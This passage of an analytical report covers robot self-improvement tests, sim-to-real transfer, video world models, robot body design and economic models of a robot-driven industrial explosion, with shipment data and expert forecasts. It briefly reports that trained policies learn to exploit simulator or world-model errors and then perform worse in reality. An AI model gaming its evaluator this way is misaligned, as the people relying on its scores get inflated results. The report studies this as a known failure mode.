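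The proposed test for robots compares the old and new improvement procedures directly. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, would give both procedures identical copies of the same robot system and the same limits on robot time, computing and human help. The gain from a procedure φ is

G(φ) = J(U(φ, x)) − J(x)

where x is the starting system, U(φ, x) is the system after the procedure has worked on it, and J is its score on independent tests. If φ is the old procedure and φ′ the new one, the quantity of interest is the average of G(φ′) − G(φ) over many runs. The new procedure's own gain must also be positive. Otherwise it could win simply by making the robot less bad than the old procedure does.

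Han and colleagues propose running the test in two ways. In one, both procedures learn from the same recordings, which shows whether the new one makes better use of data. In the other, each procedure collects its own data, so the result also depends on how well it chooses experiments.

Luo and colleagues add a control to test recursion. The agent revises its own methods twice, starting each time from the same records of new failures. For one revision it can use everything it learned from earlier repairs, and for the other that knowledge stays frozen. If the revision that uses the knowledge does better on failures neither has seen, the difference must come from what the agent learned, because extra trials or computing would help both revisions equally.

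A modest version of this test may already be feasible. Suppose a laboratory gave each of two procedures ten runs on a task like Push-T, at five robot-hours per run, then tested each resulting policy 100 times at a minute per attempt (the numbers of runs and attempts are invented). This would take about 133 robot-hours, or 17 hours on a fleet of eight. Repeating it on ten tasks would take the fleet about a week, running continuously. The human work could take longer, since someone would have to help build a reliable scoring program and a reset program for each task.

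## AI in robot simulation and hardware design

Comparing two improvement procedures on ten tasks would take eight real robots about a week. One graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. How much this speeds up robotics depends on how well policies trained in simulation work on physical robots, and on whether the policies and designs that do best in simulated tests also do best in the real world.

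### Learning to walk in minutes

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids learned to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Thousands of simulated copies of each robot practised following commands to move at a given speed and direction. The commands changed every ten seconds, and a fifth of them were to stand still. The copies were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the commands and staying upright.

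From copy to copy, the team varied the friction, the robot's mass, the response of its motors and the delay before a command took effect, and it pushed the robots every few seconds. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. The policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range of values, so it should also work on the real robot if that robot's values fall within the range. Policies trained this way worked on physical robots, and a G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

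Engineers usually have to run the policy on a robot, find something the simulator got wrong, correct the simulator and train again. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, have since cut the training time for a similar walking task to 46 seconds on four data-centre chips, not counting start-up. They train the policy inside a learned world model that runs about 65 times as fast as the simulator. So far they have tested the policy only in simulation.

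Even if these policies transfer well, faster training may not save much time overall. If each round takes 15 minutes of training and two hours (an invented figure) of work on the real robot, cutting the training to one minute would make the round only about 12% faster.

### Why handling is harder to simulate

Simulation has become the standard way to train legged robots, but most policies for handling objects still learn from real demonstrations, according to *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025). Contact explains much of the difference. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, the ground hardly moves, and the robot can correct a small slip with its next step. Handling an object involves contact in several places with something that moves in response, and a small slip may end the attempt.

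To run quickly, simulators usually treat objects as rigid, reduce a contact to a few points and use a simplified rule for friction. Real materials deform under pressure, and their surfaces alternate between sticking and sliding. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that these simplifications can produce unstable grasps and forces that don't exist in reality. Simulators also tend to leave out wear and heat.

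Randomising the physics often isn't enough. Suppose two fingers hold a cup of weight W, and the coefficient of friction is μ. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = W/(2μ)

In an invented example, the cup weighs 2 newtons and crumples at 3, and μ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. The necessary force then ranges from 4 newtons at the lowest μ to 2 at the highest, so no single force works across the whole range. The robot has to detect slipping and adjust its grip, so the simulator also has to reproduce the slip and the sensor readings correctly.

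Small errors in shape cause similar problems. An error of half a millimetre hardly matters for a robot's foot, but it can determine whether a pin fits into a hole with a tenth of a millimetre of clearance. *ConCent* (2026) therefore uses one real demonstration to infer how the objects behave in contact, then keeps the simulated training close to that behaviour. This made transfer to the real world more reliable on tasks such as insertion.

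*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists problems besides contact: noisy cameras, play and delay in the joints, and situations that never came up in training. A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Even on Push-T, a simple task, most of ENPIRE's coding agents could not repeat their simulated success on the real robot.

Walking policies can fail for the same reasons. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that policies trained only on hard, flat ground fail on carpet or grass.

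### How large is the gap?

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, measured the sim-to-real gap directly by running the same policies in both settings. The robot was a small arm that costs about $120–150 in parts. Its tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. None of the policies had trained on real data from this set-up. Each attempted 45 layouts in simulation and then the same 45 on a real table:

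| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulator overestimated every policy's performance but ranked all five correctly. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. But π0.5 had only one more real-world success than MolmoAct2, so repeating the experiment could easily swap them.

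The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place, which caused part of the gap between simulated and real results. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The simulated mass would be easy to correct, but someone had to run the real robot to discover the error. The benchmark contains only rigid objects, so the gap could be larger for cloth or cable.

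With more effort, simulation can produce a reliable handling policy. Xue and colleagues trained a G1 to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. They first trained a "teacher" policy that had the exact position of everything in the simulator. They then trained a second policy to imitate the teacher using only camera images and the robot's joint readings. On the real robot, the second policy succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials. An expert human operator succeeded every time but took slightly longer per cycle, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time.

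This took up to 64 graphics processors and 200 demonstrations that people recorded in the simulator. Training attempts started from points along those recordings. The teacher succeeded nearly 95% of the time with the demonstrations and less than 10% of the time without them.

AI can also improve the simulator. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a large pretrained model adjusts the range of simulated physics and appearances. Across six dexterous tasks, the average difference between simulated and real success rates was 8.3 percentage points, compared with 28.5 for ordinary randomisation and 19.2 for an earlier automatic method.

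Some robots that look hard to simulate show no measurable loss in performance when they move from simulation to the real world. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible arm pulled by tendons succeeded 73% of the time on each of two simulated tasks. The real arm succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at one and 18 of 23 at the other. With so few attempts, the real arm's true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%.

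A simulator that works for one set-up may not work for another. In the original tests of SIMPLER, a well-known simulator, its rankings of robot policies matched real results well. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated benchmarks with 1,115 new attempts on real robots, and Hickok reports that SIMPLER's rankings agreed only weakly with the real ones. A laboratory therefore needs to check its simulator against some real trials before using it to avoid more of them.

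### Video models as simulators

A learned world model can replace hand-written physics. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model trained on ordinary video and trains it further on recordings of a robot arm. Given recent images from three cameras and the arm's next actions, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy takes these images as its camera input and chooses its next actions, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. The model learns from the recordings how towels move, so nobody has to specify a towel's stiffness.

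Human demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them often generates a successful grasp even when the gripper should have missed. To collect more failures, Yin and colleagues let the robot play. One model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, and a vision-language-action model attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The team collected 30 hours of play in total.

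They then tested 18 policies, each with 20 real attempts and 50 generated ones. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some mismatch was unavoidable, since chance alone can easily shift a success rate measured over 20 attempts by ten percentage points.

Policies can also be trained by reinforcement learning inside the video model. This raised real-world success rates by up to 65%, starting from a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations. When the world model was trained only on human demonstrations, the policy began to exploit the model's errors, and its real-world performance got worse.

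Google DeepMind ran a larger test with a version of its Veo video model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five familiar tasks but, unlike Hickok's simulator, underestimated their success rates. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every simulator's scores.

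The team also edited the starting images to add new objects, backgrounds and distractions. The model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most. It was less useful for ranking policies on those objects, because all the policies did badly.

Researchers can also use Veo to test robots in situations that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

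But each generated attempt lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The model was also poor at simulating contact involving small objects, which limits its use for the tasks that are hardest to simulate by other means.

World models often predict success when a robot's actions would actually fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's actions in recordings of successful attempts, for example by loosening its grip or making it let go too early. They ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, then trained the world model on the results. In tests on a real arm, the model originally predicted something closer to success for 90% of failures, and retraining reduced this to 33%. In one set of simulated tasks, however, the retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful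 attempts, up from 31%.

Developers most want to test new policies, which are also the riskiest to judge with a world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations. World models are therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of candidates before the finalists go through real trials.

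### Designing the body

A simulator can also test robots that nobody has built. A simulated robot is usually defined by files that list its parts, joints and masses, often based on computer-aided design (CAD) drawings. A coding agent can edit these files, or write a script that generates the shape of a bracket or finger, much as it would edit or write other code.

AI can also search for a body and a controller together. A program proposes a body, trains a policy to control it, scores the result and uses the scores to choose the next bodies. The controller has to change with the body because, for example, a robot with longer legs needs a different gait. The idea is decades old. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built physical robots from evolved designs, with a 3D printer making the plastic parts and people fitting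 the motors.

Faster training shortens such searches. If training took 46 seconds for each new body, as it did for the simulated G1, a search could try 1,000 bodies in about 13 hours. Adding three minutes of start-up time per body would raise this to about 63 hours. Both figures optimistically assume that the G1's training settings would work for very different bodies.

A search may also favour body designs whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose one design scores 84% in simulation and another scores 75%, but the simulator overestimates the first by 31 points and the second by 9, matching the largest and smallest errors in Hickok's test. The search would choose the first design, although it would score 53% in reality and the second would score 66%.

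Engineers can reduce such errors for a robot they already have. The G1's three-fingered hand has heavily geared motors, and at first the simulated fingers didn't move like the real ones. Xue and colleagues had the real hand grasp and release, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated fingers until the movements matched. This method requires a physical hand, so it can't be used on a design that hasn't been built. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some hardware choices make a robot easier to model, so a designer can limit the problem by choosing parts that are easy to simulate or motors that someone has already measured.

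New kinds of actuator and sensor are harder to model because there may be no measurements of similar parts. Inference Magazine gives the example of a shoulder joint that uses magnets instead of gears. An AI could search for an arrangement of magnets that balances strength, weight, durability and ease of manufacture. But many new actuators and sensors use new materials, and models of those materials depend on experiments with real samples. The magazine expects very good AI to reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them. This prediction is based on argument rather than measurement, but it fits the evidence from simulated handling, where real trials keep revealing errors.

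### Speeding up a design cycle

Suppose one version of a robot hand takes five weeks to design, four to fabricate and three to test (all invented values). Design is then 5/12 of the work, and Amdahl's law gives the speedup if AI makes design 20 times faster. The table also includes two further improvements:

| | Design | Fabrication | Testing | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | – |
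| Design 20 times faster | 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 7.25 | 1.7 |
| Fabrication time also halved | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 5.25 | 2.3 |
| Testing time also halved | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.2 |

Even instant design would leave seven weeks of work per version, so any further gain has to come from faster fabrication and testing or from needing fewer versions. If the hand would normally take six versions and better simulation cut this to three, the project would take about 22 weeks with fast design instead of 72, a speedup of 3.3 with no improvement in fabrication or testing. The results on ranking policies suggest that simulation can weed out some weak candidates early, but those results come from existing robots, so they are only indirect evidence about new hardware.

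How much AI could shorten fabrication depends on how the four weeks are spent. If most of the time is spent waiting for a supplier, an AI could help by finding parts in stock or redesigning a component so that the laboratory can print it. To speed up the machining or delivery itself, someone would still have to buy better machines or pay for faster shipping.

Wear tests are harder to shorten. If each version also needed a month of hard use, the cycle would take 16 weeks without AI and 11.25 with fast design, a speedup of only 1.4. Testing ten hands at once would give a better estimate of how often they break, but it would still take a month. Engineers can use heavier loads to make parts fail sooner, but then they need to know how that damage relates to damage in normal use.

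Certification involves paperwork and physical tests. AI could draft the documents and identify missing tests before a regulator does. Video models could suggest which dangerous situations to test, as Veo did with the hand and the scissors. The time saved depends on how long the regulator takes to review the application and whether it accepts simulated results in place of physical ones.

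## Economic models of robot production and its effect on AI capability

Once engineers have a robot design that works, manufacturers still have to build millions of copies. People could do that work, as they do with cars. But robots able to run factories could also build more factories and robots, and some economic models then predict faster growth than any economy has ever had. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note.

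Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve rapidly at computer work first, and physical production to grow later and more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Robots have also been improving more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar think the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

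### People directed by AI

The explosion could begin before robots are any good. In Davidson and Hadshar's opening stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches the work and tells each person what to do next. It also coordinates large projects and redesigns whole factories. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
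|---|---|---|
| Average workers approach the level of the best | About 2 | In two studies, the very best workers produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Average firms approach the level of the best | About 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | About 2 | Davidson and Hadshar's own judgement |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. Multiplying them probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they hire better workers. Tenfold output would also take far more materials and machine time. Giving workers better advice wouldn't let a steel mill that already runs day and night make ten times as much steel. The estimate is more plausible for work that depends mostly on labour, such as laying bricks. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that workers might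 lose freedom they value.

Even a twofold gain would matter, since AI could then increase physical production while robots remained clumsy.

### Robots that build robots

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would require machines to replace them. Many kinds of machine would make parts for one another, and together they could reproduce the whole set of factories, though no single robot would copy itself. In Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines do the building because small things are faster to make.

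The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world's factories took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling with today's technology and plentiful AI labour might take about a year, although their appendix concludes with "a few years". Their evidence includes solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, each of which has doubled about every two years while in high demand.

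They expect later doublings to be faster because goods usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. From the history of other industries, they estimate that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the doubling time starts at T years and halves after every k doublings. The first k doublings take kT years, the next k take half as long, and so on. However many follow, the total time stays below

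kT(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2kT

The limit is six years if T is one year and k is three, and 30 years if T is three years and k is five. Something must stop the growth before then, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that limited energy could. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots that use as much energy as a human body. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number takes about 30 doublings, and if T is one year and k is three, the last few would take less than a day each.

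There is little evidence for these late doublings. The note's only learning rate based on robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that fruit flies can double in number in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that this proves physical things can double that quickly, but calls it weak evidence about what AI could build. The estimate for the first doubling is easier to check against real factories.

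### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Binder checks it with the US input-output tables that he also used to count the tasks needing hands. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), he supposes that robots and AI replace every worker while each industry keeps its present methods. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves. If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate g, their outputs satisfy

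x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A covers the materials and parts used up in production, D covers the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B covers the buildings and machines needed for each unit of yearly output. Binder solves for the highest possible g.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, and out of every 100 units it makes, 50 go into production and 10 replace worn-out machines, which leaves 40 for expansion. If each extra unit of yearly output requires 0.8 units of new capital, the growth rate g is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year, and output doubles in ln 2/g, or about 17 months.

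Binder's version includes 398 industries, robots that cost $30,000 each, and the computing needed to run them. It also accounts for construction delays and costlier mining. Output could double in 14 months if factories ran at emergency levels, and in nine months if they never stopped. After subtracting the share of output that people would probably consume, doubling would take 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively.

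The price of robots has little effect on this calculation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at current operating hours, because most of the investment goes into machinery, metals and construction. The result depends far more on whether the robots can do the work, and Binder assumes they can.

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes that industries can change their methods, using only techniques that already exist or once did. Automated firms could do without offices. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. And they could return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

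The older methods, however, make the forecast depend more on robots' manual skill, because much of the equipment industry has added since 1947 replaced human labour. Without that equipment, robots would have to be skilled enough to do the work well by hand.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* looks at energy. A power source can't multiply faster than it pays back the energy used to build it, so

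g ≤ 1/(payback time)

Binder estimates that solar power has a payback time of nearly 1.6 years when the whole supply chain is included. Running the economy on today's solar panels would lengthen its doubling time from about 7 months to 17. He also designs a minimal solar power system that needs to last only one year instead of 25. Even counting its factories and delays, this system could double in ten days to a month. But it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder also acknowledges that robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, which could hold growth back more than energy does.

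| Estimate | What doubles | Technology | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, at first | Robots | Today's | About a year, or a few years |
| Binder, part 1 | Industrial output | Today's | 9–14 months with everything reinvested |
| Binder, part 3 | Industrial output | Existing and older methods | 4–8 months |
| Binder, part 4 | Solar power | Advanced | 10 days to a month |
| Davidson and Hadshar, eventually | Robots | Near physical limits | Days or weeks |

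The agreement on roughly a year gives that figure some support, since Binder's data are independent of Davidson and Hadshar's. But both estimates apply to an economy in which human workers have already been replaced.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't switch to making machinery overnight. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the change, beginning with a simple case. Investors put a fraction f of national output each year into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If β is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, the new sector matches the old economy after

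t = (1/g) ln(1 + gβ/f)

Because f is inside a logarithm, even a small investment eventually has a large effect. Binder finds that the economy would double in about five years if f were 13%, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, and in about 12 years if f were only 0.1%.

In the full model, Binder uses energy production as a measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. With current operating hours and living standards, energy production takes just over four years to double, then about two more to double again. Running everything around the clock cuts the first doubling time to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

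Actual production is far lower. Firms count humanoids differently, and their counts don't agree. Fortune (2026) and CGTN (2026) give figures for 2025 from the research firms Omdia and IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts for the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint Research, Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's latest total.

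| Period | Who counted | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | Over 13,000 |
| 2025 | IDC | About 18,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 |
| January–September 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 38,000 |

Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, dominate humanoid robot shipments. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and IDC puts AgiBot's shipments at about 5,200. Omdia found that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most. By September 2026, AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

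TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which implies a doubling about every six months. On Counterpoint's figures, 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, about 45% more than the average of the previous two quarters. That suggests a doubling time closer to eight months, though a single quarter may not be representative.

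Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings. That takes ten years at one doubling a year and five years at two. Reaching 10 million from the third quarter's pace of about 64,000 robots a year would take a little over seven doublings, or about five years at eight months each. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which implies growth of only about one doubling a year from 2025.

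### Factories and gears

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would limit production if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They assume that people run the expansion without help from advanced AI or the new robots.

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Refitting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Output can fall far short of planned capacity. Agility Robotics' factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500 a year.

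The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories worldwide make about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so existing suppliers could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even with no other customers. A robot with complex hands might need three times as many reducers in total. By contrast, making a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of current camera production.

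Suppliers can expand because reducers don't require the extreme precision of chip-making. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They compare this with American wartime production. Fighter plane output grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation and nearly tripled each year after it, but the synthetic rubber industry still took four years to grow from almost nothing.

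This is probably the best available estimate of how quickly production could grow at first, because it is based on specific parts and buildings. It also supports Binder's claim that making robots would not be the slowest part of the transition. Robots building robots could speed up production later. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on their production lines.

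### Materials, demand and regulation

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times as much output would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's figures partly support this. Building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If the economy were ten times its current size, miners would be digging ore containing about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy.

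The dispute is therefore mostly about substitutes. Aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring, although the wires have to be thicker. Solar power can replace oil for many uses but makes growth slower. Binder finds that such changes would slow the early doublings without stopping them. That seems reasonable for the first two or three doublings, but 30-fold growth takes about five, and his figures for it depend on industries that would have to change their materials and energy supply at the same time.

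Growth also requires buyers, and one reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder's later article partly answers this by saying that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary demand could therefore absorb about three doublings of output. Further growth would depend on new products, or on rivalry between companies and countries.

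So far, few buyers of humanoids want them for physical labour. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots combined. DIGITIMES adds that shops, theme parks and public venues are now the main source of growth. These sales fund factories and make parts cheaper, but they are weak evidence of how many robots industry would buy.

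Governments could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that regulation could prevent a tenfold rise in the growth rate, but would probably require lasting cooperation between countries. Binder similarly expects robot factories to move to whichever places permit them. Yet his fastest estimates assume that AI removes all the time now spent on permits. AI can speed up applications, but it can't shorten a legally required three-month public consultation.

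### Will the robots work well enough?

The most important assumption is that AI-run robots can do the jobs reliably. Binder calculates that a robot working nonstop in place of people paid $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 of value a year. At a price of $30,000, it would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked at 60% of human speed for half the day would still be an excellent investment, paying for itself in about 20 weeks.

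Mistakes can change this result more than slowness does. Let a robot succeed with probability q, gain v from each success and lose c from each failure. Its average gain per attempt is

qv − (1 − q)c

At the 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial, the robot loses money if a failure costs more than 24 times what a success earns. At 99.9%, the threshold is 999 times. Dropping a metal bracket costs almost nothing, so 96% may be good enough for sorting brackets. But 96% would be far too low for installing equipment in a chip plant, where one mistake could ruin a machine worth more than the robot's lifetime earnings.

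Robots might therefore spread quickly through the parts of the economy where errors matter less, while people keep doing the delicate work. That would still increase output, until there were too few people to do the steps that robots could not do in building more robots.

### More chips and electricity for AI

Robots could make AI more capable by supplying the machines it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a complete loop in which robots mine the materials and then build and run chip factories. The chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots.

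According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, AI developers once needed only to rent small amounts of computing power, but now need new data centres and chip plants that take years to build. Epoch AI expects these delays to slow the growth of computing power.

That growth has been fast without robots. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Another four years at 2.5-fold would multiply sales about 40 times, while Binder's automated economy needs about four years to double its energy production. Developers could fill part of that gap for a while by using more efficient chips or taking electricity from other users. Robots would matter most once these options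 ran out.

How much they would help depends partly on how much of the cost is labour. If labour makes up a share ℓ of the cost of a data centre, including the labour in its materials, then free labour would let the same budget buy

1/(1 − ℓ)

times as many. With ℓ at 30% (an invented value), that is only 1.4 times as many. The larger benefit would come later, if robots could keep expanding the supply chain without waiting for more trained workers. *Explosive growth from substitution* identifies labour's share of the AI supply chain as its most uncertain variable, and notes that nobody has made a serious attempt to measure it.

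Production of advanced chips may be especially hard to speed up. One reader told Binder that chips could be the main bottleneck for the industrial explosion, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's physical capital for that, but said he hadn't investigated in detail. He may be right about the economy as a whole, but a chip shortage would still limit AI, which uses the most advanced chips.

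Extra chips also don't seem to have been the main source of recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, fewer than outsiders typically estimated. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test those algorithms. A shortage of robots is therefore unlikely to stop AI progress in the next few years, though it could become a serious limit if the supply of chips or electricity stopped growing.

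### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, machines run the experiments and software chooses which to try next. ENPIRE, which uses coding agents and robot arms, is a small example.

Most AI research doesn't need such a laboratory, because its experiments are training runs on computers. Physical experiments matter more for hardware, such as new chip materials, batteries and robot skin. Inference Magazine expects building and testing prototypes to become the limiting step in developing this hardware. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect that some technologies won't be developed until the industrial explosion, because research on them needs so much equipment.

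Automated laboratories could also help to train AI models directly, by checking ideas in chemistry or biology as proof checkers do in mathematics, but far more slowly. If an experiment took two hours of handling and three days of waiting for cells to grow (invented figures), a robot that handled the samples ten times faster would shorten the experiment by only about 2%. Running 100 of these experiments in parallel would give 100 results every three days, but an AI that needed each result to plan the next experiment would still have to wait about three days each time.

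All this would not require robots with human-like skill, either. Google DeepMind's latest robot model can transfer liquid with a pipette, but a purpose-built machine can do that too if the samples always arrive in the same type of container. General-purpose robots would be more useful for the irregular jobs between the machines, such as opening packages, clearing blockages and setting up an experiment that nobody has done before.

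### Does AI need physical experience?

LeCun expects language models to fall short in the physical world and thinks AI must learn cause and effect from more than text. Current models do have a weakness with the physical world, since they misread images and have failed at doing laundry.

These failures suggest that AI needs physical experience to do physical work, but they don't show that it needs such experience for anything else. Mathematics is strong evidence that it doesn't, since AI systems have begun to solve long-open problems, as Binder notes, without first learning to handle objects. Mathematics may be a special case, though, because a computer can check every step of a proof, while an engineer judging whether a bracket will survive rough handling has no such checker.

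Even if models need physical experience, recordings of people might supply much of it, as they already do for some robot models. Those recordings contain few mistakes, so Yin and colleagues let a robot play and added its mistakes to their video model's training. The model evidently learned something from the robot's play that it had not learned from watching people succeed. But they tested the model only on predicting what a robot arm would do.

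Most experiments have measured how much web data helps robots, rather than how much robot data helps AI with other tasks. To test LeCun's view, a developer could train two otherwise identical general models, one with a large collection of robot recordings added to its training data. The developer could then compare them on mechanical design, predicting accidents from photographs, and work with no physical content, such as law. If the recordings improved design or accident prediction, that would mean robots could make AI better at some desk work. If they improved only the control of robots, the shortage of robot data would be a problem for robotics but not for AI in general.

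## Forecasts and expert surveys on physical work

Economic models take robots' abilities as given, so estimates of when robots will gain those abilities have to come from forecasts. The largest surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. As of January 2026, it had published no newer survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from the 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents were about 15% of the researchers the survey team could reach by email, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each task received about 250 estimates of when it would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, get AI to do it within a year.

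| Task | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 | Almost certainly met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2033 at the latest | Not shown, mainly because robots are slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2033 at the latest | Probably not met |
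| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2033 at the latest | Met in effect |
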